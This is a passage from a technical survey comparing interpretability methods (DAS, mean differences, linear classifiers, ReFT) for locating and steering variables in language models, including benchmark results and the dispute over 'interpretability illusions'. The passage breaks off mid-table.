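Suppose "is" has a probability of 0.8 and "are" a probability of 0.1 before the swap, and the swap exchanges these probabilities. The ratio of "is" to "are" before the swap and the ratio of "are" to "is" after it are both 8, and the natural logarithm of their product, 64, is 4.2. A swap that has no effect scores 0. For each layer, Arora and colleagues took the position with the largest average effect, then averaged over the layers.

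DAS had by far the largest effect on every model, followed by the classifier and then the mean difference. But DAS was the only method whose training used the model's output, and Arora and colleagues wanted to know how much of its lead came from the ability to force any output at all. They therefore built control tasks that replaced the correct next words with arbitrary ones. In the pronoun gender task, for example, "dog" replaced "he" and "give" replaced "she". No model has learned a grammatical rule that connects gender with these words, so a method that only locates existing rules should have no effect on the control task. The researchers then subtracted each method's effect on the control task from its effect on the real one and called the result selectivity.

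| Model | DAS: effect | Classifier: effect | Mean difference: effect | DAS: selectivity | Classifier: selectivity | Mean difference: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 1.4B | 9.58 | 3.48 | 3.06 | 2.99 | 4.08 | 3.21 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

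After the subtraction, the classifier scored higher than DAS on models with at least 160 million parameters, and the mean difference did so on models with at least 1.4 billion. On the largest model, DAS lost about three quarters of its score, which means that it could make gender or number control "dog" and "give" almost as well as the right words. Arora and colleagues concluded that much of the advantage of DAS comes from its access to the outputs during training.

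The control is less fair than it looks, though. The mean difference depends only on how the examples divide into two groups, and the control tasks keep that division. Its direction is therefore the same in both tasks, and there is no particular reason for a swap along it to favour "dog" over "give". The same holds for the classifier. Subtracting the control result barely lowers these methods' scores and sometimes raises them, because at some positions their swaps happened to shift the arbitrary words the wrong way. DAS trains a new direction for the control, which shows what the search can do when there is no rule to find. This doesn't mean that three quarters of its effect on the real task is spurious, since the direction for "he" and "she" may be a different one.

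The methods agreed more closely on where the variable is. In Pythia 1B, Arora and colleagues traced how a negation such as "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" leads the model to continue with "any" instead of "some". Information about the negation moved from the first word to "that", then to "has", and in later layers to "landed". DAS and the classifier had their largest effects at roughly the same positions along this path, so either would have been enough to locate the variable.

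In their multilingual study, Boguraev and colleagues used a similar control with arbitrary words, but they tested only DAS, so their results do not change the ranking of the methods.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Unlike both of these studies, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) did not include a mean difference. Its track for causal variables compares DAS with methods that select features from a fixed list of neurons, principal components or sparse autoencoder features. An optimiser learns which features to swap, so these methods also train on swaps, but unlike DAS they cannot create new directions.

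The benchmark includes multiple-choice questions with two variables, the position of the correct option and its letter. As in the question about coconuts, swapping in the source's position should not also swap in the source's letter. The table gives the IIA in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B (2024), first averaged over layers and then for the best layer.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | Sparse autoencoder | Whole activation |
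|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, science questions | 88 / 99 | 85 / 100 | 84 / 100 | 74 / 94 | 68 / 100 |
| Answer position, science questions | 74 / 84 | 69 / 82 | 72 / 83 | 55 / 67 | 47 / 72 |
| Answer position, simple colour questions | 77 / 91 | 66 / 73 | 53 / 74 | 58 / 65 | 46 / 68 |
| A city's continent | 75 / 83 | 68 / 80 | 62 / 74 | 64 / 72 | 53 / 62 |
| Carry digit in addition | 54 / 65 | 47 / 58 | 37 / 56 | 38 / 55 | 35 / 45 |

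In the first row, the methods score almost the same at their best layers, because copying the source's entire activation also copies its answer. In the other rows, the swap must not copy everything from the source, and DAS scores highest. Its lead over well-chosen neurons is small for the science questions and large for the colour questions, which had only about 100 training examples.

Even DAS does poorly on the carry digit. In one test pair, the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47. The base carries a one and the source does not, so transferring the source's carry value to the base should change the answer from 42 to 32. *MIB* reports only faint signs of success for Llama and chance-level results for Gemma 2 2B (2024). It suggests that the models may have no such variable or may represent it non-linearly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later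 competition built on the benchmark, entries with non-linear functions improved substantially on the earlier methods. However, a more flexible map can also fit more by accident, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that the map describes the model better.

These results don't show that DAS would beat a mean difference, because the benchmark doesn't include one. The carry digit has two values, so a single difference would be enough. Four answer positions would need up to three differences, and the subspace they span could be tested with the same swaps as a DAS subspace.

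### From a source's value to a learned value

A swap needs a source input, which is impractical when the aim is to control what a model writes. Representation finetuning, introduced in *ReFT* (2024), removes the source. Its main version, LoReFT, keeps the learned subspace of DAS but also learns what to write into it. If the matrix R has the *k* directions of the subspace as its rows, the swap and the new edit are

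swap: **h** + Rᵀ(R**s** − R**h**)

LoReFT: **h** + Rᵀ(W**h** + **c** − R**h**)

This edit uses W**h** + **c** in place of the source's coordinates R**s**, where the matrix W and the vector **c** are learned along with R. For example, in two dimensions, let R = (1, 0), W = (0, 0.5) and **c** = 2. The activation **h** = (3, 1) has the coordinate 3 in the subspace. The edit replaces this coordinate with 0.5 × 1 + 2 = 2.5, which produces (2.5, 1).

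Two simpler edits are special cases of this formula. If W = 0, every input receives the same coordinates **c**. If W = R, the two terms in **h** cancel, leaving **h** + Rᵀ**c**, which is ordinary steering with a fixed vector. A second version, DiReFT, trains faster because it doesn't require the directions to be perpendicular and doesn't subtract the old coordinates.

LoReFT trains an edit to make the desired responses more probable while the model's own weights stay frozen. It uses no hypothesised algorithm or counterfactual labels, so a successful edit shows that writing into a subspace controls the output, but not that the model normally stores the variable there. The edit also has more parameters than a mean difference. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) treats LoReFT with four directions as a competitive baseline for steering. In a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, such an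 edit has 32,772 learned parameters, about eight times as many as a steering vector.

### AxBench: detecting a concept and writing about it

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested a direction found by averaging and one found by optimisation, applying the same operation to both. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the labels of a sparse autoencoder, and used two layers in each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B (2024). Each method received 144 training texts per concept, half with the concept and half without.

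The optimised direction comes from ReFT-r1, a one-dimensional method that Wu and colleagues developed for the benchmark. It learns a single vector **w** for both detection and steering. Each token's score for the concept is **h**·**w**, with negative values set to zero. During training, the method averages the highest scores in a text, multiplies **w** by that average and adds the result to every activation. It then adjusts **w** to make responses containing the concept more probable, with a penalty that keeps the remaining scores low. At test time, it steers by adding a multiple of **w**, as one does with the mean difference.

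Wu and colleagues measured detection as the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it, so chance is 0.5. For steering, they added the vector while the model responded to ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency, and the final score was the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a 0 on any criterion makes the final score 0, so a response that mentions the concept and ignores the instruction receives 0. They chose the steering strength for every method and concept on half of the instructions and scored the responses to the other half.

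| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The mean difference, the classifier and ReFT-r1 show no statistically significant differences in how well they detect concepts. In steering, ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as the mean difference on average, and at least 1.9 times as high at each of the four layers, while the classifier scored less than half as high as the mean difference. Choosing a better detector among the autoencoder's features raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

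ReFT-r1 and the mean difference both add a vector, so the gap between them must come from the vectors. Optimisation alone does not explain the gap, because the vector in the last row of the table was also optimised and hardly worked. Its training raised the probability of the desired responses without the link to detection. LoReFT did better than ReFT-r1, but it has more directions and sets coordinates instead of adding to them, so we cannot tell which of these changes helped.

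The training texts may also have weakened the mean difference. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts with the concept, and the Gemma model wrote those without it, so the mean difference includes differences between the two models' writing as well as the concept. Matched texts from one writer might have narrowed the gap, because Xenos and colleagues nearly halved the score of a similar vector by skewing the topics of its training texts.

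*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the low ranking of sparse autoencoders. It uses the same ratings on Gemma 2 9B and argues that these autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Wu and colleagues had themselves blamed part of the poor result on shallow automatic labels for the features.

### Steering towards 32 languages

Mean differences work much better when the target is the language of the response. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (2024) answers 70 questions, each available in 32 languages, and must respond in a given target language regardless of the question's language. The score is the harmonic mean of how often the response is in the target language and how relevant a judge model finds it.

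| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | 84.5 |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.1 |
| Instruction in English | 67.7 |
| Instruction in the target language | 67.3 |
| Linear classifier | 48.6 |
| Mean difference of sparse autoencoder features | 42.3 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 23.6 |
| Principal components | 15.1 |

The mean difference scored above 90 for 19 of the languages. It did badly on Tibetan (8.5), Maltese (15.6) and Georgian (32.9), and at least one of the two instructions worked better for each of these. The instructions scored only 7.1 when the target was English, because the model tended to stay in the language of the question.

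The classifier was again accurate but steered poorly. From layer 14 onwards it identified the language with more than 99 per cent accuracy, but its steering score was 9.0 for Greek and 13.5 for Ukrainian, compared with 88.4 and 92.9 for the mean difference. The averages used 10 million tokens per language, whereas the classifiers used 100,000 samples per class. More data could hardly have improved the classifier's accuracy, but it might have changed its direction.

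Prompting won on *AxBench* and lost on *CLaS-Bench*, which probably reflects the tasks as much as the methods. A language model wrote a prompt for each concept on *AxBench*, whereas the prompts on *CLaS-Bench* were one-line additions such as "Respond in German". A language also shifts the activations at nearly every token in a consistent way, so an average over millions of tokens captures it well, while an average over 72 texts about a bridge draws on much less data.

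Personal writing preferences are relatively hard to steer. In 2026, researchers tested steering vectors for style preferences in summaries and emails on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The vectors worked well for some traits and poorly for others, and vectors computed from examples of a style could have a weaker effect on these writing tasks. Combining several vectors weakened the expression of each trait. Different ways of combining them did not prevent this, and stronger steering made the text less coherent.

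### Predicting, transferring and pushing

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, adopt the term "predict/control discrepancy" for cases where the features that best predict a model's behaviour are not the ones that best change it. Interchange interventions add a third test to prediction and control, and a simple approximation shows why each test can favour a different direction.

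Assume that moving the activation by a small amount along a direction **v** changes the score of some output in proportion to a fixed weight *g*. Detection depends on how cleanly the coordinate along **v** separates the two classes and does not involve *g*. Steering by a step of length α changes the score by α*g*, regardless of how the coordinate varies between inputs. A swap changes the score by the difference between the source's and base's coordinates, multiplied by *g*, so it involves both. Consider three perpendicular directions:

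| Direction | Average coordinate for the two values | Inputs on the correct side of zero | Weight *g* | Average change from a swap | Change from a step of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 and 1, without variation | 100% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | −3 and 3, with some variation | 90% | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| C | −0.1 and 0.1, with much variation | 55% | 5 | 1 | 5 |

A is the best detector, B has the largest effect in a swap, and C is the best direction to push along. The mean difference is (2, 6, 0.2), so it points mostly along B. A step of length 1 along it raises the score by 1.14, compared with 5.10 for a step of the same length along the vector of weights, (0.1, 1, 5). Optimising a steering vector on the model's output can recover those weights, but averaging activations cannot.

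Linear discriminant analysis is an extreme case of choosing a direction for detection. It divides the mean difference by the variance within the classes. If two coordinates vary independently, with mean differences of 2 and 0.1 and variances of 4 and 0.0025, the resulting direction is proportional to (0.5, 40), which is almost entirely the second coordinate. A swap along this direction moves the activation by only about 0.125 on average, although the class means are about 2 apart. This fits the method's results on *CausalGym*, where it had an effect of only 0.27 on the largest model, and its score of 23.6 on *CLaS-Bench*. The variances are also hard to estimate in large models, whose activations have more entries than *CausalGym* had training examples.

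Bhalla and colleagues found the reverse on four models released between 2019 and 2024. They asked for simple topics in 210 open-ended prompts and compared methods using edits of equal size. For concrete topics, the most effective edits came from the logit lens, which reads and writes activations through the model's own output matrix. It needs no examples, and its directions are defined by their connection to particular output words. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that classifiers and steering vectors did worse because they picked up spurious correlations. All the edits tended to make the text less coherent, and prompting did better than any of them.

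The table doesn't show how much steering reduces a text's fluency and relevance. A long text needs both, so the best steering vector raises the concept without disturbing much else. On *AxBench*, larger steering steps made the responses less relevant for every method, and ReFT-r1 had the highest concept scores at any given level of relevance. A swap usually tests only the next word, and the size of its change is set by two real inputs rather than by a strength that a researcher tunes.

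### Comparisons still missing

None of these experiments tests whether a mean difference isolates a variable as well as DAS does. In *CausalGym* and in the simple sentiment prompts, the two texts in a pair differ only in the words that carry the target variable, so a swap can transfer the entire difference between them and still succeed. The paired review phrases also differ in other ways, but the test measures only the answer about sentiment, so it would not detect any other change. RAVEL and *MIB* penalise side effects, but they do not include the mean difference among the methods they compare. A fair comparison would use the subspace spanned by the differences between, for example, the average activations for each continent, give DAS the same number of dimensions, and score both methods on transfer and isolation.

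Among the steering benchmarks, *AxBench* includes relatives of DAS but not DAS itself, and *CLaS-Bench* includes neither. Tigges and colleagues added multiples of a sentiment direction to GPT-2's activations, and the continuations of a positive review became steadily more negative, but they did not compare the five directions in this way. ReFT-r1 has not been tested on the swaps in *CausalGym*, which could show whether its advantage over the mean difference in steering also holds for swaps.

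The direct comparisons of swaps are also old, covering models from 2019 and 2023 with at most 6.9 billion parameters. The share of the DAS effect that the control tasks could reproduce grew from about half in the smallest model to three quarters in the largest.

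## How a swap can succeed through a direction the network does not use

In the control tasks of *CausalGym*, DAS found directions that worked even though the network had no rule to follow. Makelov and colleagues had described in 2023 how such directions could arise. In their account, a swap can change the output as if it had changed the variable, while acting through a pathway that stays inactive on ordinary inputs. They call this an interpretability illusion.

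### The argument

When a swap along a direction **v** produces the counterfactual labels, it is tempting to conclude that the network carries the variable along **v**. The argument against this conclusion has four steps:

1. A swap along **v** can change the output as intended only if the coordinate along **v** differs between base and source, and if moving the activation along **v** changes the output.
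2. One vector can take these two properties from two unrelated directions, a disconnected one that varies with the variable and a dormant one that can move the output.
3. On ordinary inputs, neither of those directions transmits the variable to the output.
4. A swap along the vector can therefore succeed even though the network does not use the vector to transmit the variable.

Step 1 follows from the formula for a swap, **b** + (**v**·**s** − **v**·**b**)**v**, where **b** is the base activation and **s** the source activation. The swap adds nothing if **b** and **s** have the same coordinate along **v**, and what it adds has no effect if the output does not depend on that coordinate.

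A direction is disconnected if we can set the activation's coordinate along it to any value without changing the output. For the hidden activation of an MLP layer, every direction in the nullspace of W_out is disconnected. A direction is dormant if swapping in the coordinate from another ordinary input hardly changes the output, but setting it to some other value would change the output substantially. In the simplest case, the coordinate is the same for every ordinary input, so a swap doesn't change it.

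The argument concerns only successful swaps. Failed swaps can mislead too, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, because the network may store the variable in a second place, or other components may compensate for the change.

### The patched activation

Let **n** be a disconnected direction and **u** a dormant one, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. We swap along their sum, rescaled to length 1:

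**v** = (**n** + **u**)/√2

Suppose that the source's coordinate along **n** is larger than the base's by δ, while their coordinates along **u** are equal. The coordinates along **v** then differ by δ/√2, and the patched activation is

**b** + (δ/√2)**v** = **b** + (δ/2)**n** + (δ/2)**u**

The swap has moved the activation by δ/2 along **u**, although base and source did not differ in that direction. In an MLP layer, W_out maps the part along **n** to zero, so the layer's output changes by (δ/2)W_out**u**. Swapping along **n** alone would add δ**n**, which W_out maps to zero, and swapping along **u** alone would add nothing. Only swapping along the combined direction changes the output, because it turns part of the inputs' difference along **n** into a change along **u**.

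The two directions need not have equal weight. If **v** makes an angle α with **n**, the swap moves the activation by (δ/2) sin 2α along **u**. This movement is largest at 45 degrees, so Makelov and colleagues expect the strongest illusory directions to be about half disconnected and half dormant. But swapping along a vector only 10 degrees from **n** still moves the activation by 0.17δ along **u**, about a third of the maximum.

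Larger subspaces can behave the same way. Makelov and colleagues note that one can add directions whose coordinates barely differ between base and source, since these contribute almost nothing to the swap. However, if the subspace contains both **n** and **u**, the swap copies both coordinates exactly, so the coordinate along **u** keeps its ordinary value and the output does not change.

### A network with three hidden neurons

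Makelov and colleagues illustrate the argument with a network that returns its input. For an input *x*, the hidden activation and the output are

**h** = (*x*, 0, *x*)

*y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃ = *x*

The neuron *h*₁ is disconnected, because the output does not depend on it. *h*₂ is dormant, because it is always 0 but would change the output if we changed its value. *h*₃ receives the input and passes it on.

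We now take *x* = 1 as the base, with activation (1, 0, 1), and *x* = 5 as the source, with activation (5, 0, 5). A swap that transfers the input should change the output from 1 to 5. As before, the change in output equals the difference in coordinate times the output change per unit step.

| Direction swapped | Difference in coordinate | Output change per unit step | Patched activation | Output |
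|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | 4 | 0 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₂ | 0 | 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₃ | 4 | 1 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 2.83 | 1.41 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2, the mean difference | 5.66 | 0.71 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Swapping along the mixed direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 works as well as swapping *h*₃, although it leaves *h*₃ at its old value. The swap raises *h*₂ from 0 to 2, and the weight of 2 turns this into the missing 4. For any base *x* and source *x*′, the patched activation is ((*x* + *x*′)/2, (*x*′ − *x*)/2, *x*), and the output is (*x*′ − *x*) + *x* = *x*′. The mixed direction therefore has a perfect IIA, and more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish it from *h*₃.

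The weight must be 2 because the swap moves *h*₂ by only half the difference. With a weight of 1, the output would be 3. Such an exact match may be rare in a trained network, but in a task with two possible answers, the effect only has to be large enough to flip the answer.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that the product in the table approximates the effect of a swap in networks generally, provided the change in the activation is small. Their formula is

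change in output ≈ (**v**·**Δ**)(**w**·**v**)

where **Δ** = **s** − **b**, and **w** is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. In the three-neuron network **w** = (0, 2, 1), and the formula is exact because everything is linear. As **v** turns through all possible directions, the change in output takes every value between −4.3 and 8.3. Infinitely many directions give exactly 4, so a loss that asks for an output of 5 cannot single out *h*₃.

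A loss that rewards ever larger changes would push the output past 5, the value that copying the source's whole activation gives. The largest change comes from the direction halfway between **Δ** and **w**, about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71) here, which gives an output of 9.3. Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that a large effect does not show that a direction isolates the variable more cleanly.

The illusion also occurs in two dimensions. Let **Δ** = (1, 0) be the difference between the inputs and **w** = (0, 1) the output weights, so the inputs differ only in a coordinate that doesn't affect the output. Swapping the whole activation changes nothing, but swapping along (1, 1)/√2 changes the output by 1/2. Disconnected and dormant directions can also contribute only part of an effect. If **w** = (1, 1), the first coordinate transmits the variable, and swapping it changes the output by 1. Swapping along the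 direction halfway between **Δ** and **w** changes the output by 1.21, because it also changes the second coordinate, which is the same for both inputs.

### Why a mean difference does not activate a dormant direction

Every activation in the three-neuron network is a multiple of (1, 0, 1), so the difference in means between any two groups of inputs lies along this vector. A swap along it copies the source's whole activation, including the 0 in *h*₂, so it transfers the input without using the dormant neuron.

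Suppose the coordinate along a dormant direction **u** is nearly the same for all ordinary inputs. Its average is then nearly the same in any two groups, so **u**·**d** ≈ 0 for every difference of means **d**. A swap along **d** moves the activation only along **d**, which is nearly perpendicular to **u**, so it cannot move the activation far along **u**, either for individual pairs or on average.

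Suppose the average difference is 4 along a disconnected direction and 0.1 along a nearly dormant one, so **d** = (4, 0.1). For a pair with this difference, a swap along **d** moves the nearly dormant coordinate by 0.1, as an ordinary change of input would. A swap along (1, 1)/√2 moves it by 2.05, about twenty times as far.

The formal definition of a dormant direction also covers some directions along which activations vary a good deal. Suppose a coordinate lies between 0 and 3 on ordinary inputs, and later layers respond only when it exceeds 10. A difference of means can point along this direction. Swapping the coordinate between two ordinary inputs has no effect, but steering with a large enough multiple of the difference-of-means vector would push it past 10.

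A mean difference can also include disconnected directions. Half of the squared length of (1, 0, 1) lies along *h*₁, which does not affect the output. Swapping along this vector still gives the correct result here because it copies the whole activation, just as swapping all three neurons would. Its success therefore does not show that the input is located in *h*₃.

Averaging does not use the output, so it does not favor combining a direction that varies and a direction that affects the output. DAS training favors this combination whenever it lowers the loss, and the loss does not distinguish the combination from *h*₃.

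### The row-space test and the objection to it

To detect the illusion in an MLP layer, Makelov and colleagues split a learned direction into its part in the nullspace of W_out and its part in the row space, then swap along the row-space part alone. If the original effect depended on the disconnected nullspace part, it should mostly disappear. An effect that remains about as strong is evidence against an illusion. A second check compares how much the activations vary along each part, because they should hardly vary along a dormant one.

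Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, apply the test to the three-neuron network. They find that it rejects *h*₃, the very neuron that Makelov and colleagues regard as the correct answer. The row space of the output weights is the line along (0, 2, 1), and the part of *h*₃ = (0, 0, 1) on this line is (0, 0.4, 0.2). The difference between source and base is (4, 0, 4), whose product with the row-space part is 0.8. The swap then adds 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.32, 0.16), which gives

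(1, 0.32, 1.16) and an output of 2 × 0.32 + 1.16 = 1.8

The full swap of *h*₃ gives 5, so only a fifth of the effect remains. By this standard, the correct direction is an illusion.

This calculation uses the row-space part at its reduced length. A swap along a subspace requires a vector of length 1, and Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the part before swapping, according to a footnote in the reply. The table shows the results of both versions for the three directions that gave an output of 5.

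| Direction | Row-space part | Output without rescaling | Output with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₃ | (0, 0.40, 0.20) | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, 0.57, 0.28) | 2.6 | 5 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2, the mean difference | (0, 0.28, 0.14) | 1.4 | 5 |

Without rescaling, the mixed direction keeps more of its effect than either of the others, so the test favours the direction it was meant to expose. With rescaling, all three pass, because the row space in this network is a single line and the row-space part of each direction becomes the same vector, (0, 2, 1)/√5. Swapping along that vector gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, because the swap copies the only coordinate that affects the output. Neither version of the test distinguishes *h*₃ from the mixed direction.

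The second check is no better, because the mixed direction again looks the least suspicious. For all three directions, the two inputs' coordinates along the rescaled row-space part differ by 1.8. Their coordinates along the rescaled nullspace part differ by 3.6 for *h*₃, 2.2 for the mixed direction and 5.4 for the mean difference.

Rescaling removes the apparent illusion for *h*₃ in this network, although Wu and colleagues claim in their footnote that it would make the illusion even larger. It lengthens the row-space part both where the swap reads the activation and where it writes to it, so the change in output rises from 0.8 to the full 4. Rescaling both parts inside the reply's formula for the lost effect, (**Δ**·**v**_null)(**v**_row·**w**), would raise its value from 3.2 to 8, which would match the footnote's claim. But the rescaled parts no longer add up to *h*₃, so the formula no longer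 measures the difference between the two swaps.

The objection still applies after this correction, but in another form. Wu and colleagues wanted to show that the test rejects a good direction. The rescaled test no longer does so, but it accepts a bad one, which is no better for a test that should tell the two apart. Their general explanation also holds. The activations that inputs can produce in this network form the line along (1, 0, 1), and this line need not be perpendicular to the nullspace of the output weights. A direction that carries a variable can therefore have a large disconnected part, because the network computes something that the next step ignores.

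The inference criticized in the original argument still fails, because swapping along the mixed direction succeeds on every pair by changing the value of a neuron that is 0 on every input. Wu and colleagues object to calling such a case an "illusion" and would rather treat it as a discovery about distributed representations.

### Rotating the hidden layer

Both sides point out that how the network is described depends on the choice of axes. In an appendix, Makelov and colleagues rotate the hidden layer so that the mixed direction becomes one of the new axes. The rotated network computes the same function, but the directions have different roles.

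| Axis | Coordinate for input *x* | Weight in the output | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | *x* | 0 | disconnected |
| *h*₂ | 0 | 2 | dormant |
| *h*₃ | *x* | 1 | carries *x* |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71*x* | 1.41 | carries *x* |
| (−1, 1, −2)/√6 | −1.22*x* | 0 | disconnected |
| (−1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 | 1.73 | dormant |

The first three rows use the original axes and the last three use the rotated ones. On the rotated axes, the mixed direction receives the input and passes it on, as *h*₃ does on the original axes. The neuron *h*₃ becomes a combination of the disconnected and dormant axes, with no part along the mixed direction. Someone who started from the rotated axes would have called *h*₃ the illusory direction.

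Wu and colleagues rotate the axes differently, keeping *h*₃ and replacing *h*₁ and *h*₂ with (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2. The three axes then contribute *x*, −*x* and *x* to the output. Described this way, the network holds three copies of the input, two of which cancel. Swapping along the mixed direction replaces only the first copy, which gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. Wu and colleagues see this as a case of multiple causal abstractions, where one network fits several high-level descriptions equally well.

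Some further swaps distinguish these descriptions. Suppose that only the mixed direction and *h*₃ store *x*. Replacing both copies with the source's value should then give the source's output of 5, but the patched activation is (3, 2, 5) and the output is 9. The description with three copies predicts this, since 5 − 1 + 5 = 9. It also correctly predicts that swapping the negative copy alone gives 1 − 5 + 1 = −3. So an account that includes the mixed direction must also include its cancelling partner, which a single successful swap would not have revealed. Wu and colleagues make a related point when they suggest matching all the hidden directions to variables to tell such descriptions apart.

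### What could give one set of axes priority

Makelov and colleagues answer the rotation argument by pointing to the boundaries between a model's components. In a transformer, the residual stream can carry a variable past an MLP layer that plays no part in the task. The layer still reads the residual stream, so its hidden activation depends on the variable, and much of the resulting variation can fall in the large nullspace of W_out. Other hidden directions can write into the part of the residual stream that later layers read, even if they never do so for this variable.

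The three-neuron network has the same structure if we treat *h*₁ and *h*₂ as the hidden activation of an MLP layer and *h*₃ as the residual stream that bypasses it. Swapping the whole MLP layer gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, so the layer as a whole does not transmit the input. The layer's mean difference lies along *h*₁, and swapping along it also gives 1. But swapping along the mixed direction, which lies entirely inside the layer, gives 5, so swapping part of the layer has an effect that swapping all of it does not.

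Once we draw this boundary, the row-space test works. The layer's output weights are (0, 2), so the row-space part of the mixed direction lies along *h*₂. This neuron is 0 for both inputs, and a swap along it gives 1 with or without rescaling. *h*₃ belongs to the other component, where it has no nullspace part to remove, and swapping it still gives 5. The test failed earlier because it treated all three neurons as one component, which is how the 2024 conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper describes the example. Atticus Geiger co-authored both that version and the reply.

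Boundaries between components also limit the rotation argument. A rotation that turns the mixed direction into an axis carrying *x*, and makes *h*₃ part disconnected and part dormant, would have to mix the MLP layer with the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues object to such mixtures because components seem to do different kinds of work. For example, attention heads often dominate tasks that manipulate text in the prompt, whereas MLP layers contribute to recalling facts. This objection does not rule out Wu and colleagues' rotation, which mixes only *h*₁ and *h*₂ and so stays inside the MLP layer. We can therefore still use the description with two cancelling copies.

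Makelov and colleagues argue that this description is implausible. Any MLP layer between a component that writes a variable and one that reads it should contain such a pair of directions, almost regardless of the layer's weights, and their experiment with random weights in GPT-2 supports this. But researchers who trace how models perform particular tasks usually find that most components contribute little, so it would be surprising if every layer in between held two strong signals that cancel exactly. Makelov and colleagues concede that whole attention heads sometimes counteract one another, and that they have no definition of a true explanation by which to judge the alternatives.

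Their practical advice is to look for variables at bottlenecks, especially in the residual stream, where no connection bypasses the activation being changed. This avoids cases where a component transmits nothing but one of its directions still controls the output, though it does not exclude every mixed direction. The full hidden layer of the three-neuron network is a bottleneck, since all information about *x* passes through it, and a swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 succeeds there too. The residual stream is safer only to the extent that later layers leave few of its directions unread.

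## The dispute over illusory subspaces in GPT-2

The three-neuron network has weights chosen to make the mixed direction work exactly. To see whether anything similar happens in a trained model, Makelov and colleagues studied GPT-2 small (2019) on a task for which other researchers had already identified the components involved. They ran DAS in an MLP layer that seemed to contribute nothing to the task, and in the residual stream beside it. Wu and colleagues later repeated both searches and got almost the same accuracies, so the dispute is mainly about how to interpret them.

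### Indirect object identification

In this task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is the indirect object, "Mary", which appears only once, while the subject, "John", appears twice. The sentence can also open with "When John and Mary", and the answer is still "Mary".

In 2023, Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small solves this task. According to Makelov and colleagues' summary of that work, four attention heads (separate units within the attention layers) in layers 7 and 8 write a signal into the residual stream at the last token. The signal mainly encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11, called name movers, use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the last position as the prediction. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 8 is the ninth of twelve.

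The causal variable is the order of the two names. Suppose the base is the first sentence above and the source is the second. In the source, the repeated name comes first, so the signal steers the name movers towards the second name. The second name in the base is "John", so transferring the order alone should make the model answer "John", although "Mary" is correct for both sentences. A subspace that only copied the source's answer would make the model answer "Mary" and fail this test.

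Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on several hundred pairs. Half of the pairs used the same two names in the base and source, and the other half used four different names. The test sentences used a new template and new names, objects and places, so a direction could not succeed by fitting particular words from the training set.

### Fractional logit difference decrease

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Let *D* be the score of the indirect object minus the score of the subject. On the test sentences, *D* averages about 3.3, which means that the model considers the correct name about 27 times as likely as the other one (e^3.3 ≈ 27). The fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD) measures how much of this preference a swap removes:

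FLDD = 1 − *D*_after / *D*_before

Researchers average the FLDD over all pairs. If a swap lowers *D* from 3.3 to 1.65, the FLDD is 50 per cent. If *D* falls to 0, the two names have equal logits and the FLDD is 100 per cent. If *D* falls to −1.65, the wrong name has the higher logit and the FLDD is 150 per cent. A negative FLDD means that the swap increased the correct name's lead over the wrong one.

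IIA counts only the swaps that change the model's answer, while FLDD also measures partial effects. Makelov and colleagues prefer FLDD here because several components share the order signal. Four heads write the signal and three heads do most of the reading, so changing one component may shift the scores without changing the answer.

### A direction in the layer-8 MLP

The MLP in layer 8 lies between the heads that write the order signal and the heads that read it, but Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it. Its hidden activation at the last token has 3,072 entries, and W_out maps a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. The table shows the results when Makelov and colleagues swapped different parts of this activation.

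| Part swapped | FLDD | IIA |
|---|---|---|
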